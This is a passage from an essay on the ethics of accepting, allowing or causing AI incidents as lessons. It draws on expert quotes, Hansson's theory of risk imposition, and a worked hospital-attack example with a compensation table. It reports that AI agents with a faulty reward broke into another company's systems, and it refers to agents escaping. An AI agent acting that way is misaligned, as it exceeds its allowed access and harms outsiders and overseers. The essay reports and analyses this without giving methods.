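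Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, expects the larger disaster by the end of 2027. He imagines an AI-powered attack that causes a long power failure or brings down the financial system. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that such an attack "may be enough to make people really pay attention" and that "we could recover from it".

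The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the unnamed head of an AI company told him that governments would not intervene effectively until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. The executive considered such a disaster the best case, because the alternative was a later catastrophe that might be irreversible. Russell told NDTV that the executive thought a disaster of that scale "would get governments to regulate".

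Some experts saw the July break-in as part of the trial and error of improving cybersecurity, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that the abilities that let a model attack computers also help people defend them. He added that OpenAI needs to raise money, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

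Russell rejects the charge that such warnings are hype, recalling in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that Sam Altman was warning about extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the warnings are only about money, but a company can believe a warning and still profit from it. A desire for publicity also cannot explain the break-in, since Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

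Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to more capable AI, told the Associated Press that people should take the break-in as a warning "to not make them smarter". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that the break-in "proves a point we've long believed", that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders. The two men drew nearly opposite lessons, and each had held his view beforehand. A larger disaster might get governments' attention without settling what they should do.

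It might even lead them to do the wrong thing. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

There is also some evidence that governments can act without a disaster. Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the American Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because tests had revealed alarming hacking abilities. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, but it had intervened without waiting for anyone to die.

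### Expecting a disaster, allowing one and causing one

The executive may be right that a limited disaster soon would be better than an irreversible one later. A doctor might think that a mild heart attack is the best hope for a patient who ignores all her advice, but it would still be wrong for her to withhold his medicine to cause one.

Gilman complains that the industry's leaders have "quietly made peace with needing a disaster". Comparing death tolls can seem to justify accepting a disaster rather than just expecting one. In Gilman's account, Russell puts the toll of Chernobyl at around 4,000 lives and that of COVID at 20 million. If only the total matters, an AI disaster that kills 4,000 people is worthwhile as long as it reduces the chance of one that kills 20 million by more than 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the political effects of a disaster that precisely. If companies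 respond by racing to build defensive AI, the chance of the larger disaster could rise by just as much. The calculation would also justify *causing* the smaller disaster, which is a strong reason to think it leaves something out.

Antifragility can justify learning from an incident that has already happened. Doing so adds no harm, and ignoring the lesson would not undo the victims' loss. This is a reason to investigate every serious incident, but not to want another. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar point in July when he called for action to prevent such incidents "rather than attempting to clean up the damage after the fact".

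Declining to prevent an incident can be reasonable when prevention costs too much. A hospital cannot guard against every possible attack, and spending more on computer security leaves less for nurses. Allowing an incident for the sake of the lesson is much harder to justify, because anyone who knows enough to prevent it usually knows most of the lesson already. If a developer knows how its agents could escape, it can close the route and publish what it found. Letting them escape would mainly add public alarm, and the developer would be using the victims to create it.

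Causing an incident is acceptable in a drill, where the harm is small, the organisers can call it off, and the people exposed have agreed to it or lose very little. If a health ministry secretly attacked one of its own hospitals to make the others more careful, it might reduce the total harm, but it would be using that hospital's patients without their consent.

Releasing a new AI model to learn from its use falls somewhere between allowing harm and causing it. The developer does not want anyone to be harmed, but it knows that among millions of users some probably will be. It cannot tell who they will be, so it imposes a risk on each user.

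### The ethics of imposing a risk

OpenAI won some praise in July for disclosing what its agents had done. David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, told people to save the celebration for "when they stop putting my life at risk". He objects to being put at risk, so his complaint does not depend on whether OpenAI learned anything.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has developed this kind of objection into a theory. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and then compare the total risk with the total benefit. Hansson starts instead from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is a plausible example. Motorists put pedestrians in some danger, but most pedestrians also ride in cars or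 buses, depend on goods that lorries deliver, and benefit from the same speed limits.

A patient whose hospital uses AI to read her scans may be in a similar position, since the technology that puts her at some risk also benefits her. But criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never bought any. Its patients bear the risk without the benefit, so on Hansson's view somebody owes them either protection or a share of the gains. Russell describes the extreme case in remarks reported by Fortune (2026), where he says governments are letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

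Hansson's condition is hard to apply. Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk, and nobody can check whether each arrangement benefits everyone it exposes. A strict reading would let one unlucky person block a vaccine that protects millions. The condition works better as a requirement that people who impose a risk be able to explain what those exposed get in return.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also explains why some victims attract more concern than others. He imagines three chemicals that each cause cancer in five of the 1,000 people exposed to them. The first causes a liver cancer so rare that doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent, so the increase is detectable but nobody knows which patients the chemical harmed. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, an increase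 nobody can distinguish from chance. The suffering is equal, but societies spend far more to save people they can identify. Before an AI disaster, nobody knows who its victims will be, which makes it easier to call the disaster a best case. Even after the victims are identified, the people saved by the lesson never find out that it saved them.

Taleb himself sets a limit on gaining from disorder. Verraes (2013), in *Antifragile*, quotes what Taleb calls the chief ethical rule: "Thou shalt not have antifragility at the expense of the fragility of others." Read literally, this rule conflicts with Taleb's account of restaurants, in which diners eat better because some owners go bankrupt. The most natural way to reconcile the two is that the owner chose to open a restaurant and would have kept the profits. An AI company breaks the rule on either reading if it keeps the revenue from a model and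 learns from the model's failures while strangers suffer the damage.

### A hospital loses a day

In a hypothetical case, 100 hospitals use similar record systems. Criminals use an AI model to find a way into one hospital's system and shut down its computers for a day. The hospital loses $5 million and postpones 30 operations, and a woman with a stroke dies because her ambulance has to drive to the next town. Each of the other 99 hospitals has a 5 per cent chance of suffering the same attack over the following year. After reading the investigators' report, each spends $20,000 on repairs that cut the chance to 1 per cent.

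The repairs cost about $2 million in total and prevent about four attacks, which would have cost $20 million. After subtracting the first hospital's loss as well, the hospitals as a group are $13 million better off, and they have probably saved some lives. The total hides how differently the people involved have fared:

| | What they lost | What they gained | Did they agree to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
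| Patients at the first hospital | A day of care and, for one, her life | A safer hospital, if they return | No |
| The first hospital | $5 million | Better defences | It chose its record system, but not the attack |
| The other hospitals | $20,000 each | A much lower risk | They took no part in the attack |
| The AI developer | Perhaps some reputation | Revenue, and knowledge of how criminals use its model | Yes, when it released the model |

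The burden is unequal even among the patients. A frail man may not survive a week's delay to his knee operation, though a healthy man can wait that long. Toxicologists face the same difficulty with hormesis. According to *The Molecular Mechanisms of Adaptive Response Related to Environmental Stress*, old people, children and fetuses can be at risk from doses that others tolerate, because their defences respond poorly.

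Compensation would change some of this. Each of the other hospitals expects to save about $180,000 after paying for its repairs, so each could contribute $50,000 to cover the first hospital's loss and still save about $130,000. If the lesson is as valuable as its admirers claim, those who benefit can afford to pay for it. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry, which already has such an arrangement. When an accident at one American reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the law requires all the other operators to contribute.

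Liability could also prevent some attacks. Before the first attack, the 100 hospitals could expect five a year, at a total cost of $25 million. Suppose the developer could have blocked one in five with a safeguard costing $1 million. The safeguard would have saved the hospitals $5 million, but a developer that pays for none of the damage saves money by leaving it out. If the law made the developer pay a quarter of the losses, the safeguard would cut its expected liability by $1.25 million, so the developer would have a reason to install it.

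Courts would first have to decide who was responsible. The criminals are the most to blame, but the police may never find them, and the hospital may have left a known flaw unfixed for a year. In incidents without a criminal, such as the July break-in, how people describe the AI agents can affect who is held responsible. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the agents "rogue", because they had a faulty reward and were working on a task people had given them. If she is right, whoever set the task and the reward is responsible.

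Neither remedy works for the worst losses. No payment helps the woman who died, and compensating her family is no substitute for asking her first. A company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. If a disaster ruined society, there would be no court to hear the case.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

The debate over hormesis is a useful precedent because there, too, a claim about benefits became a claim about what people should have to tolerate. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, criticised scientists who wanted regulators to assume that toxic chemicals are beneficial at low doses. In a letter the next year, they objected that Calabrese and a co-author were promoting changes that, by the pair's own account, would make the values used to assess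 cancer risk 100 to 200 times higher. Even if a small dose of a chemical helped some people, it would not follow that a factory may release more of it. The factory would save money, and its neighbours would receive a dose that nobody had chosen for them.

Anyone who defends exposure to AI incidents because society will learn from them should be able to answer five questions:

1. Could people have learned the same thing more cheaply? If paid testers could have found the way into the hospital in a week, its patients suffered for a lesson that was already for sale. The investigators' report may still have been necessary to persuade the other hospitals to act, but then the obstacle was their attention, and a regulator with the power to order repairs could have dealt with that.

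2. Does the worst case have a limit? Hansson describes checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would happily say that he knew it was unloaded, until somebody asked to point it at his head and pull the trigger. A developer may similarly trust its sandbox when it is testing a model that writes poems but need far stronger evidence for one that can attack power stations. When Hinton says that people could recover from an AI Chernobyl, he is assuming a limit that the attackers may not respect.

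3. Does the party that accepts the risk also bear it? A company that tests an AI agent on its own payroll system has a strong reason to be careful. The executive who described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case would share some of the danger, but so would millions of people who own no part of his company and had no say.

4. Did anybody name the expected improvement beforehand? "Every ward will keep a paper copy of its drug charts" is something a hospital can check. "Governments will wake up" is not, because it leaves open which law they should pass. Anyone who can name the law can start campaigning for it now.

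5. What result would count against the claim? Soares was unsure whether the July break-in would wake people up, and said, "If this doesn't, maybe the next incident will." That is a reasonable hope, but as a theory it could survive any number of incidents that changed nothing. A believer could instead commit to giving it up if, say, an AI accident killed 100 people and no major country passed a binding law within two years.

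Netflix's experiments on its bookmark service do well on these questions, partly because the viewers who briefly lose their place in a film get a more reliable service in return. The executive's argument does badly on all five, though it may still be an accurate forecast of how governments behave. The hospital attack also does badly if judged as a plan, but nobody planned it, and the other hospitals were right to learn from it.

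### The victims of caution

A rule against all risk would also kill people. Suppose a new AI tool that detects blood poisoning would save ten lives a week across a country. If hospitals waited six months for more tests, about 260 people would die whom the tool would have saved. The delay would be justified if the tests uncovered a fault that would have killed 400 people, but not if the fault would have killed 50. The patients who die during a delay are statistical victims in Hansson's sense, because their families never learn that an available tool would have saved them. They deserve as much weight as the patients whom a faulty tool would harm.

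Untested defences can also lead to deaths. If a hospital never switches off its computers for a drill because a few patients might wait longer, it exposes many others to a backup plan that may not work.

This is a strong objection, but few critics of the AI companies ask for zero tolerance. Hansson argues only that it would be indefensible to ignore early signs of danger until they amount to scientific proof. Russell wants companies to meet safety requirements before they release a system, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. Aeroplanes still crash and medicines still have side effects, so he is asking for a known and acceptable level of risk.

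People also sometimes use the objection to defend more than it supports. It is reasonable to accept some faults in the blood-poisoning tool because it saves lives, and the patients who face its faults are largely the ones it helps. That reasoning doesn't extend to tolerating an attack on a hospital's computers, which has no such benefit for patients, or to leaving out a safeguard that would have blocked the attack without delaying the tool.
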